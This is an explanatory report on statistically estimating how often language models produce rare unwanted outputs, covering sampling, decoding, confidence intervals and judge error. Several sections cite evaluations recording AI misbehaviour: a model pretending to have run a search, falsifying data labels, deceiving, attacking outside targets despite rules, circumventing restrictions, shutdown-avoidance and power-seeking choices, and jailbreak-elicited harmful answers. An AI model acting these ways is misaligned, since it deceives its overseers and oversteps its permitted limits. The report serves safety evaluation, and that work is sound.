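# Estimating how often queries from a distribution elicit a given output from a language model

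## What is estimated, and the two sources of chance in it

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in a piece of text (the query) and produces another (the output). Before releasing a model, its developer tests it for unwanted outputs, such as instructions for making a poison or claims to have done work it never did. Some of these outputs are so rare that a test of ordinary size will almost certainly miss them, yet common enough to occur every day in public use. The methods described here estimate how often such outputs occur, usually from far fewer queries than the model will answer after release.

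Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,000 queries, sees no failures, and releases it to a public that sends a billion queries a day. If the model fails on one query in a million, on average, the expected number of failures in the test was 3,000 × 0.000001 = 0.003, so about 997 out of 1,000 such tests would find no failures. The expected number in a day of use is 1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000, or about one every minute and a half.

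Those sizes are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users in August 2026. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in the real world. Larger tests can still miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI worked with about 1.3 million real conversations, and they warn that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

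The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one failure. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equal in a footnote on this exact case. They are approximately equal only when the expected number is well below one.

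### How a model produces an output

Models handle text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given the text so far, a model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A higher logit means a likelier next token. To turn logits into probabilities, the software divides each logit z by a setting called the temperature, T, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they sum to one:

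probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole step until the output ends.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At temperature 0.5 they are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so the least likely token is about fifty times rarer even though the model has not changed. Any behaviour that depends on that token also becomes rarer. An estimate of how often a model does something therefore holds only for a specified temperature.

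The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so by convention the software always picks the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and it always gives the same output for the same query.

At any other temperature, a query has a vast number of possible outputs. The probability of each output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. An output of ten tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about one in a thousand. An evaluator who can read a model's token probabilities can therefore calculate a particular output's probability without sampling until it appears.

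### The query distribution, the target behaviour and the judge

The query distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which the model's inputs are drawn. Researchers have chosen very different distributions. Wu and Hilton used artificial text in which every token is drawn independently at random. In one of their distributions, each query starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by random capital letters and punctuation. Jones and colleagues had another model write queries designed to extract dangerous information. Williams and colleagues sampled real ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after one of its user messages, so a single query can be a long exchange.

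The choice matters because a rate depends on both the model and the query distribution, so a figure like "one in a million" has no definite meaning unless the query distribution is given. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts by converting random numbers into strings of tokens. This gives them an exactly reproducible D for comparing models, but they say the resulting probabilities do not estimate what happens in deployment.

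The target behaviour is a yes-or-no property of an output. B(o) is 1 if the output o has the property and 0 if not, and the judge is whatever computes B. Wu and Hilton's judge only checks whether the model's next token is one particular token. Eshra and colleagues' judge checks whether a response exceeds a set number of tokens. For most behaviours that worry developers, though, the judge is itself a language model. To detect the event "the model writes buggy code", Wu and Hilton suggest giving the code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and counting the event if the reply ends in YES.

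Using a model as the judge adds further choices, such as the cut-off score. The judge that Angell and colleagues use for harmful answers gives each output a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count an output as harmful at 0.75 or above. A cut-off of 0.5 would define a different event, with a rate at least as high. Strictly, then, every estimate is of how often the judge gives a positive verdict. Williams and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which come from graders they validated but do not consider perfect.

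With these pieces in place, the elicitation probability of a query x is

p(x) = the probability that B(o) = 1, where o is one output sampled for x.

The term comes from Jones and colleagues; Angell and colleagues call the same quantity the query-risk. It distinguishes queries that look identical in a test. A query that drew a refusal when an evaluator tried it once may have p(x) = 0, 0.0001, or 0.2. Angell and colleagues found harmful queries that produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such rare outputs to safety training, which pushes unwanted responses into the tails of a model's output distribution, where they are atypical but still possible.

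### Which query arrives, and which output is sampled

Chance enters twice when a deployed model fails. First a query arrives, one of the many that might have. Then the model samples an output for it, again one of many. The average rate takes in both:

average rate = E[p(x)] = Σₓ D(x) p(x)

The probability that a single response to a random query shows the behaviour is the average of the queries' elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often each query arrives.

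Very different models can have the same average rate. Suppose model A has p(x) = 0.000001 for every query, while model B has p(x) = 1 for one query in a million and p(x) = 0 for all the others. Both have an average rate of one in a million. If a billion independent queries arrive and each gets one answer, the number of failures has the same distribution for both models, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

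The two models behave differently when a query is repeated. A user who keeps resending one query to model A needs a million attempts on average to see the failure. With model B, most users would never see the failure no matter how many times they resend their query, but anyone who finds a triggering query gets the failure every time and can tell others how to get it. Testers can therefore eventually expose model A's failure by sampling a single query repeatedly, but they need to try new queries to find model B's. Real models fall between these two, with elicitation probabilities that differ from query to query by many orders of magnitude.

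Researchers often remove one source of chance to study the other. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in sampling the output, so every p(x) is either 0 or 1. The average rate is then the triggering share, the fraction of queries whose one output shows the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding so that their probabilities depend only on the prompt distribution. Fixing the query removes the randomness in drawing it and leaves p(x) for that query.

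Williams and colleagues include both sources of chance. They take sampled conversations, have the new model write one fresh reply to each, and run a grader over the replies. The share it flags estimates the average rate, which they call prevalence. One behaviour they track is "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In real use of GPT-5.4, they measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 turns, an average rate of about 0.00035. This average could come from a few kinds of question that trigger the behaviour nearly every time, or from many that trigger it occasionally.

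### Counting, and reweighting when counting fails

The obvious way to estimate any of these quantities, plain sampling, is to draw queries and outputs as they would occur, run the judge, and divide the number of hits by the number of draws. Each draw is a new query with one output when estimating the average rate, and a new output for the same query when estimating p(x).

The method needs hits. If the probability is well below 1/n, then n draws will nearly always produce none, and as Wu and Hilton point out, an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. (How much an evaluator may conclude from a count of zero is a matter for confidence intervals.)

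Importance sampling is the standard way round this. Instead of drawing from the original distribution, call it P, the evaluator draws from another distribution Q under which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. Q is the proposal. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by the same quantity:

Σₒ P(o) B(o) = Σₒ Q(o) × [P(o) / Q(o)] × B(o)

The left side is the probability of the event under P. The right side is an average over draws from Q in which every hit counts for P(o)/Q(o) instead of 1. This ratio is called the draw's weight. Draws that are not hits have B(o) = 0 and contribute nothing.

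Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under the original distribution and 0.1 under the proposal, and the proposal makes every way of producing the event 100 times more likely. Each hit then has weight 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, the evaluator expects 100 hits, which would give the correct estimate, 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.001. With plain sampling, the evaluator would expect only one hit in 1,000 draws and would have a 37% chance of getting none.

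The result in that example depends heavily on the weights being equal. Suppose instead that the event can happen through either of two wordings, with original probabilities 0.0009 and 0.0001, and that the proposal produces the first with probability 0.0001 and the second with probability 0.0999. The proposal still yields about 100 hits in 1,000 draws, which seems like enough. But nearly all of them are the second wording, with a weight of about 0.001, and in nine runs out of ten the first wording never appears. Those runs give an estimate near 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. In most of the remaining runs the first wording appears once, with a weight of 9, and raises the estimate to about 0.009, nine times the true value. The average over many runs is still exactly 0.001, so the estimator is unbiased, as the identity implies, but a single run is likely to be far off.

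A good proposal therefore has to produce the behaviour often, and produce its different forms in roughly the same proportions as the original model would. The perfect proposal would generate only hits, each in proportion to its original probability, so every draw would carry the same weight, equal to the probability being estimated. Angell and colleagues note that sampling from this proposal is generally intractable, so in practice everyone uses approximations. Any proposal must also give some probability to every hit that the original distribution can produce, because weighting cannot correct for outputs that are never drawn.

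Reweighting works for either source of chance. Wu and Hilton apply it to queries, drawing more of those likely to trigger a chosen token. Angell and colleagues apply it to outputs, sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. Reweighting requires the ratio P(o)/Q(o), or its counterpart for queries, which limits where it applies. For outputs, the evaluator needs the token probabilities of both models. Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for queries, the evaluator needs the exact probability of each input sequence. These probabilities are available for artificial text made of independent tokens, but not for a log of real conversations.

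### Three questions

Wu and Hilton asked what share of inputs triggers a fixed output, in their case a single token chosen by greedy decoding. Angell and colleagues asked how likely a single query is to elicit a behaviour when the model samples its output. Jones and colleagues asked how the risk grows with the number of queries, so that developers might use a small evaluation to forecast the risk in a large deployment.

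Parulekar and Liu continue work on the first question in Wu and Hilton's setting, using the same deterministic decoding and studying probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The third question depends on the second, since forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues start from the elicitation probabilities of the test queries. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, as a proxy, because repeated sampling took too much compute for most of their experiments. The probability of one sentence leaves out the many other ways a model can word the same dangerous information.

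## Deterministic or sampled output: choosing the event to count

An evaluator must first choose between greedy decoding and sampling. Under greedy decoding, the test measures a single figure, the share of queries that trigger the output. If outputs are sampled, each query has its own probability of eliciting the output, so a test of 100 queries gives 100 probabilities, and the headline figure depends on how the evaluator summarises them.

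Suppose one of the 100 queries has p = 0.9 and also triggers the behaviour under greedy decoding. Another has p = 0.3 and does not trigger it greedily. The remaining 98 have p = 0.001 each, and none of them triggers it greedily. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

- The triggering share is 1 / 100 = 1%.
- The average rate is (0.9 + 0.3 + 98 × 0.001) / 100 = 1.298%, or about 1.3%.
- The share of queries with at least one hit in 1,000 samples each is about 64%. Each of the 98 unlikely queries has a 1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63% chance of at least one hit, so about 62 of them will have one, and the other two queries almost certainly will.

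The 64% depends on the number of samples. With one sample per query the expected share is 1.3%, the same as the average rate. It rises to 2.9% with 10 samples, 11% with 100 and nearly 100% with 10,000, although the model has not changed. (The behaviour frequency, which a later section covers, instead counts the queries whose p(x) exceeds a threshold: 1% of them at a threshold of 0.5, 2% at 0.2.)

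The right figure depends on how people will use the model. If each query gets one sampled answer, the average rate gives the expected number of failures. If users can resend a query until they get what they want, the share of queries with at least one hit is closer to what they will experience. The triggering share suits an application that runs at temperature 0, but it can mislead in other cases. If a developer fixed only the query with p = 0.9, the triggering share would fall to zero, while the average rate would still be 0.4% and the 1,000-sample share 63%.

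### Ten thousand samples per query

Angell and colleagues measured the gap on real models. They took 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details, and added no jailbreaks. For each query, they generated one greedy output and 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 from each of five safety-trained models, and their judge scored every output. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful output.

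| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five queries out of 313. About 230 of the queries drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, but an evaluator who saw only the greedy outputs would conclude that the model refuses nearly everything.

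The order of the models can change too. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. With sampling, Angell and colleagues report that Llama gives harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen until about 1,000 samples per query, when the order reverses. This can happen if, for example, one model has p = 0.6 for 5 queries in 100 and p = 0 for the rest, while another has p = 0.001 for all 100. With one sample per query, the first model produces 3 hits on average and the second produces 0.1. With 10,000 samples per query, the first has hits on 5 queries and the second on practically all 100. The second model is therefore safer for someone who asks each question once, but will probably give in to someone who keeps asking a particular question.

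A query with one harmful output in 10,000 counts toward the 74.0% as much as a query with 9,000, so the figure doesn't mean that 74% of such requests get a harmful answer. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would give a false hit on 63% of queries, even for a model that never produced anything harmful. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that. Even if all of Olmo's hits were false, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. The same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B would produce false hits on 17.9% of queries, far short of 74.0%.

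Angell and colleagues say existing safety evaluations take one or a few outputs per query. A test that takes one output per query measures the triggering share if decoding is greedy and estimates the average rate if outputs are sampled. Either way the result is a single percentage, so readers can't tell which event the evaluator counted unless the report gives the temperature.

### When the greedy result determines p(x)

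There is one case in which the greedy result and the sampled probability are closely linked. If a model must answer with one of two tokens, whose logits are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

The probability p is above 0.5 exactly when z₁ is greater than z₂, which is also when greedy decoding picks the first token. Changing the temperature moves p towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so at any temperature the greedy answer shows the behaviour exactly when p is above 0.5.

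Jones and colleagues used this in their tests of misaligned actions. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for uses such as sales or medical assistance. They gave the model being tested questions with two possible actions, one of which showed a trait such as power-seeking or avoiding shutdown. They counted a system prompt as inducing a misaligned action if it raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 0.5, since the model would then select that answer.

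With more than two possible tokens, greedy decoding can miss the target behaviour even when p, the probability that a sampled output shows it, is above one half. If three tokens have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the second and third both count as the target behaviour, then p is 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the first token, so its output never shows the behaviour.

The link also breaks when the model writes something before its answer. Many current models generate a passage of reasoning first, and some do not let users turn this off: in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the company lists always-on thinking as a change that can break existing code. The probability of answering A is then an average over every passage of reasoning r that the model might write:

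p(A) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(A | r)

Greedy decoding follows only one of these passages. That passage may lead to B even if most of the others lead to A.

For long outputs, the greedy result barely constrains p(x). Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the most likely token has a 95% probability at every step. The greedy output then has a probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and the other 99.4% belongs to outputs that greedy decoding never produces. We therefore know only that p(x) is at least 0.006 if the greedy output shows the behaviour, and at most 0.994 if it doesn't.

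Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A the model has two equally likely continuations, and after B it has only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an output with probability 0.3, though the output that starts with B has probability 0.4.

Refusals are a common case. If the first few words of a refusal have a probability of 70%, and the model complies whenever it starts any other way, the greedy output is always a refusal but p(x) is about 0.3. The query with p = 0.3 in the example above could be such a query.

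### A sampled model as a deterministic function

Mathematically, the sampled problem is a deterministic problem with a larger input. To draw a token, the software can generate a random number u between 0 and 1 and compare it with the cumulative probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, a u below 0.867 gives the first token, a u between 0.867 and 0.984 gives the second, and a higher u gives the third. Computers usually generate the whole series of random numbers from one starting number, the seed. Once the query x and the seed s are known, nothing random remains, and the output is

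o = M(x, s)

where M is an ordinary deterministic function. Then p(x) is the share of seeds for which query x shows the behaviour, and the average rate is the share of query–seed pairs:

average rate = Pr[B(M(x, s)) = 1], with x drawn from D and s drawn uniformly

This is the triggering share of a model whose input is the pair (x, s). With 1,000 equally likely seeds, the example of 100 queries has 100,000 pairs, of which 900 + 300 + 98 = 1,298 show the behaviour, which again gives 1.298%. Wu and Hilton's estimation problem includes this case, since they allow any function from inputs to outputs and any formally definable input distribution. They call their single-token experiments unrealistic because a developer worried about one token could filter it out.

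Despite the equivalence, some methods for deterministic outputs are not useful for sampled ones. Methods that search for rare triggering queries (the subject of a later section) rely on similar queries having similar effects, so that changing a word can bring the model closer to the behaviour. But neighbouring seeds give unrelated series of random numbers, so finding one seed that works does not help to find another.

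Some companies that sell access to language models let customers set the seed. Cohere, for example, tells developers that repeating a request with the same seed will give the same tokens, but warns that this may no longer hold after the model is updated. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling. Differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can also change the output, even with greedy decoding.

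### Whether temperature 0 gives one output

Deployed models often give different outputs for the same query even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to the way servers group queries. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' queries together in a batch, and the order of additions depends partly on the batch's size. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of a query's logits. If two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token.

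Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 32,640 next-token choices, processing the texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of choices overall. When they repeated the runs with one text at a time, none of the choices changed.

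At a rate of 0.19% per token, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change if changes were independent. In a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a model's answers differed somewhere between a batch size of 1 and a batch size of 32. Training the model to widen the gap between the top two logits lowered this to 38.1% but also reduced accuracy somewhat. They also found that the effect can vanish at particular text lengths. One model showed no effect at 512 tokens but small shifts in more than half of its choices at 256. An evaluator who tests only one length could wrongly conclude that the system is deterministic.

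Most changes in wording will not change a judge's verdict, so these figures overstate the effect on the triggering share. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites more direct evidence on verdicts. When Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, the software that runs the model, the success rate of jailbreaks moved by 8.9 percentage points. Part of the variation between engines came from different default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and part came from arithmetic.

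Deterministic serving is possible but slow. SGLang, a widely used open-source engine, does not give deterministic results by default at temperature 0, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduces a mode that does. In an experiment for *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed deterministic output to a batch cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification, and seldom for serving the public. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the company's Ruby library, notes that results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

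A simpler remedy for evaluators who run a model on their own hardware is to use FP32, a number format that keeps more digits than the commonly used BF16. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy results across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially in BF16 and hardly at all in FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty likewise saw no changed tokens in FP32, which they say takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

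Even at temperature 0, a query to a public service may trigger the behaviour on some runs and not on others if the top candidates for the decisive token are nearly tied. Its p(x) then lies between 0 and 1. This could matter more for rare behaviours than for common ones, if many of the queries that trigger a rare behaviour only just do so. An evaluator can check for such queries by running the same set at several batch sizes and counting how many verdicts change.

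Outside evaluators may not be able to request greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 can fail if they set the temperature. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings. With such models, outside evaluators can only count outputs sampled at the temperature the provider has chosen.

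### Three ways to specify the target

The evaluator must also decide which outputs count. Jones and colleagues used three proxies for useful instructions on making dangerous substances, which a harmless example can illustrate. Suppose a shop instructs its customer-service model not to reveal the discount code MAPLE, and an evaluator wants to know how often it does.

The proxy that takes the least compute is the probability of one exact output, such as "The discount code is MAPLE". Since the evaluator already has the whole sentence, a single run of the model over the text gives the probability of every token in it. If those probabilities are 0.02, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of the sentence is their product, about 0.002. The proxy leaves out other outputs that give the code, such as "Use MAPLE at checkout", so the true rate can be much higher.

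Another proxy is the probability of a keyword given the text before it in the chosen sentence. In this example, the probability of "MAPLE" after "The discount code is" is 0.3. Computing it takes the same single run, but the result is about 140 times larger because it leaves out the chance that the model would start the sentence that way. Jones and colleagues used keywords to forecast how many queries would exceed thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, since the probabilities of full sentences were mostly too small to reach them. They note that the keyword probability describes a real attack only if the attacker can prefill the output by writing its opening words and having the model continue. Not every service allows this. For example, Anthropic lists prefilling among the features that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

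The proxy closest to the real question is the probability that a sampled output contains the keyword anywhere. It covers all the wordings that use the keyword, but the evaluator has to generate complete outputs and count those that contain it. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs per query for 10,000 queries, and 500 per query for substances where fewer than 10 queries had produced a hit. That comes to at least a million full outputs, compared with 10,000 short runs for either of the proxies that need less compute. Even so, 100 samples will usually include no hits for a query with p = 0.001.

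A keyword check also misclassifies some outputs. If a customer asks whether the code is MAPLE and the model replies that it cannot confirm that the code is MAPLE, the check counts a leak. Jones and colleagues reduced this problem by removing queries that already contained the keyword. The check also misses a leak if the model reveals the code indirectly, as "the tree whose leaf is on Canada's flag". A judge model that read the whole output could classify both cases correctly, but it would need another model call for every sample.

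## Estimating the rate by plain sampling

Researchers use plain sampling to check the methods that need fewer samples. To estimate the average rate this way, an evaluator draws m queries, samples k outputs for each, and divides the number of outputs that match the target by mk. A report of the result should give m, k, the temperature and a confidence interval.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The most familiar procedure takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but this is unreliable when there are few hits. With no hits, the interval has zero width, which would mean the rate is known to be exactly zero. With one hit, the lower limit is negative.

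### Clopper–Pearson intervals and the rule of three

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids both problems by working directly from the binomial distribution. If n independent outputs include s hits, its two limits are the rates that satisfy

Pr(at most s hits, if the rate is p_upper) = 0.025

Pr(at least s hits, if the rate is p_lower) = 0.025

Statistics packages compute the limits of the Clopper–Pearson 95% confidence interval as percentiles of the beta distribution. For s hits in n outputs, the lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(s, n − s + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(s + 1, n − s). With 3 hits in 10,000 outputs, the estimate is 0.03% and the interval runs from 0.006% to 0.088%.

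With no hits the lower limit is zero, so evaluators usually put the whole 5% on the upper side. The probability of no hits in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. (Keeping 2.5% on each side gives 3.7/n, so two reports of the same result can state slightly different limits.) The test of 3,000 queries at the start of this report, which found no failures, therefore has an upper limit of 0.1%. At a billion queries a day, that result is compatible with anything from no failures to a million a day.

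When there are hits, their number determines the precision. The standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

relative error ≈ 1/√(np)

where np is the expected number of hits. An estimate based on 100 hits has a relative error of about 10%, and one based on 10 hits about 32%, whether those hits came from a thousand outputs or a billion.

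### Dividing a budget between queries and outputs

An evaluator who can afford N outputs in total must decide whether to spend them on many queries or on repeated outputs for fewer queries. For one query, the share of hits among k outputs has mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/k. Averaging over m independent queries gives

variance = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

where Var(p) is the variance of the elicitation probability from query to query. Since m = N/k, this equals

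variance = (k × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]) / N

A larger k only increases the first term, so one output per query is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different statistic, assuming new prompts are freely available. At k = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary binomial variance, with the average rate as p. The Clopper–Pearson interval is then valid however much p(x) varies between queries.

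How much repeating queries increases the error depends on how much the model's p(x) varies across queries. If every query has the same p(x), Var(p) is zero and repetition doesn't increase the error. If every p(x) is 0 or 1, a second output for the same query adds no information. In an intermediate case, 1% of queries have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0, so the average rate is 0.0001. With 100,000 outputs in total, the relative error is then 32% at one output per query, 45% at 100 per query and 104% at 1,000 per query.

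New queries are not always free. Someone may have to write them, or set up files and tools for an agent to work with. If a new query costs c times as much as one more output, minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

best k = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p))

In the example above, the ratio of the two variances is 100, so k should be 10 if a new query takes as many resources as an output and 20 if it takes four times as many.

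Queries can also run out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways of spending a fixed number of model calls on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Adding questions reduced the error only until all 200 were in use. After that, spending the remaining calls on new wordings of the prompt worked better.

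An evaluator who wants p(x) for individual queries, for example to find out which ones a persistent user could exploit, needs repeated outputs, though not necessarily the same number for each query. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tests an adaptive method that keeps returning to prompts whose status is still uncertain. After an average of two outputs per prompt, the method had tried every prompt at least once on three of the four benchmarks, but only 51% of the prompts on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. The estimate for an untried prompt comes entirely from the prior, the assumption made before seeing data.

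### Near-duplicate queries

The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes independent outputs. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 templates and fills each with 100 different names, producing 10,000 queries. If the names make no difference to the model, the test in effect contains only 100 distinct queries. If there are no hits, the upper limit is then 3%, not the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 outputs.

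Most cases are less extreme. If the queries come in groups of b, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same group, the variance is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor of

1 + (b − 1)ρ

With b = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so 10,000 outputs carry about as much information as 917 independent ones. The same formula applies to repeated outputs for one query, with b = k.

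When there are enough hits, the evaluator can calculate a rate for each template and estimate the standard error from the spread between templates, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates. With no hits, both methods give a confidence interval of zero width. A cautious evaluator can then apply the rule of three to the number of templates. Queries written by a language model need the same care, because a model asked for 100,000 prompts is likely to produce many that differ only in detail.

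### Rates that developers have published

Developers publish counts like these in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An early example is the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI used GPT-4o as a monitor, with instructions to look for deception in o1-preview's answers to synthetic prompts. It flagged 180 of 102,443 answers, which the card gives as 0.17%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several counts. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn for each. A monitor graded the new turns for severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to and probably not anticipate, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The card also includes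 results from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which tested whether Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack outside targets during simulated cybersecurity challenges that explicitly ruled out internet access.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites another count, from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues on training models not to scheme. In that study, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini produced no cases of misgrading in 2,800 runs.

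The intervals below are Clopper–Pearson intervals, or rule-of-three limits where there were no hits. They treat the outputs as independent and the judge's verdicts as correct.

| Event | Hits | Outputs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception flag, o1-preview | 180 | 102,443 | 0.176% | 0.15% to 0.20% |
| Flag at level 3 or above, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.11% to 0.17% |
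| Flag at level 3 or above, GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Flag at level 4, GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 54,218 | 0 | below 0.0055% |
| Falsified labels, GPT-6 Astra | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Falsified labels, after a warning about harms | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | below 0.015% |
| Attack on outside target, GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Misgrading, o4-mini version | 0 | 2,800 | 0 | below 0.11% |

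The o1 card and Apollo's test both give 0.17%, but for different quantities. OpenAI estimated an average rate from about 100,000 prompts. Apollo ran one simulated task 10,000 times, so its figure estimates the elicitation probability for that task and provides little information about other tasks.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports some test results only as percentages, without sample sizes. In simulated workplaces, it lists Astra at 0.0% for destructive actions, service disruption, weakening security and circumventing restrictions. Because these figures are rounded to one decimal place, 0.0% can mean any observed share below 0.05%. With 1,000 runs, there were no hits, and the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. With 10,000 runs, there could have been up to four hits, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

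A measured rate of 0.0% doesn't mean the true rate is zero, as one row of that table illustrates. When OpenAI added instructions telling Astra when to stop and ask for approval, the rate of service disruption rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, although the overall rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. The instructions are unlikely to have caused more disruption, so the rise is probably due to chance. That would mean the true rate was already above zero before OpenAI added them.

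Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. By the rule of three, observing no failures also doesn't establish a failure rate of zero in the tested setting.

### When most of the flags are false

So far the hits have been whatever the judge flags. Let θ be the true average rate, r the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags). The share of outputs it flags is

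q = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the true rate is 0.0001 and a judge flags 90% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless outputs, then among a million outputs it will flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 harmless outputs. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, and the raw estimate is nearly eleven times too high.

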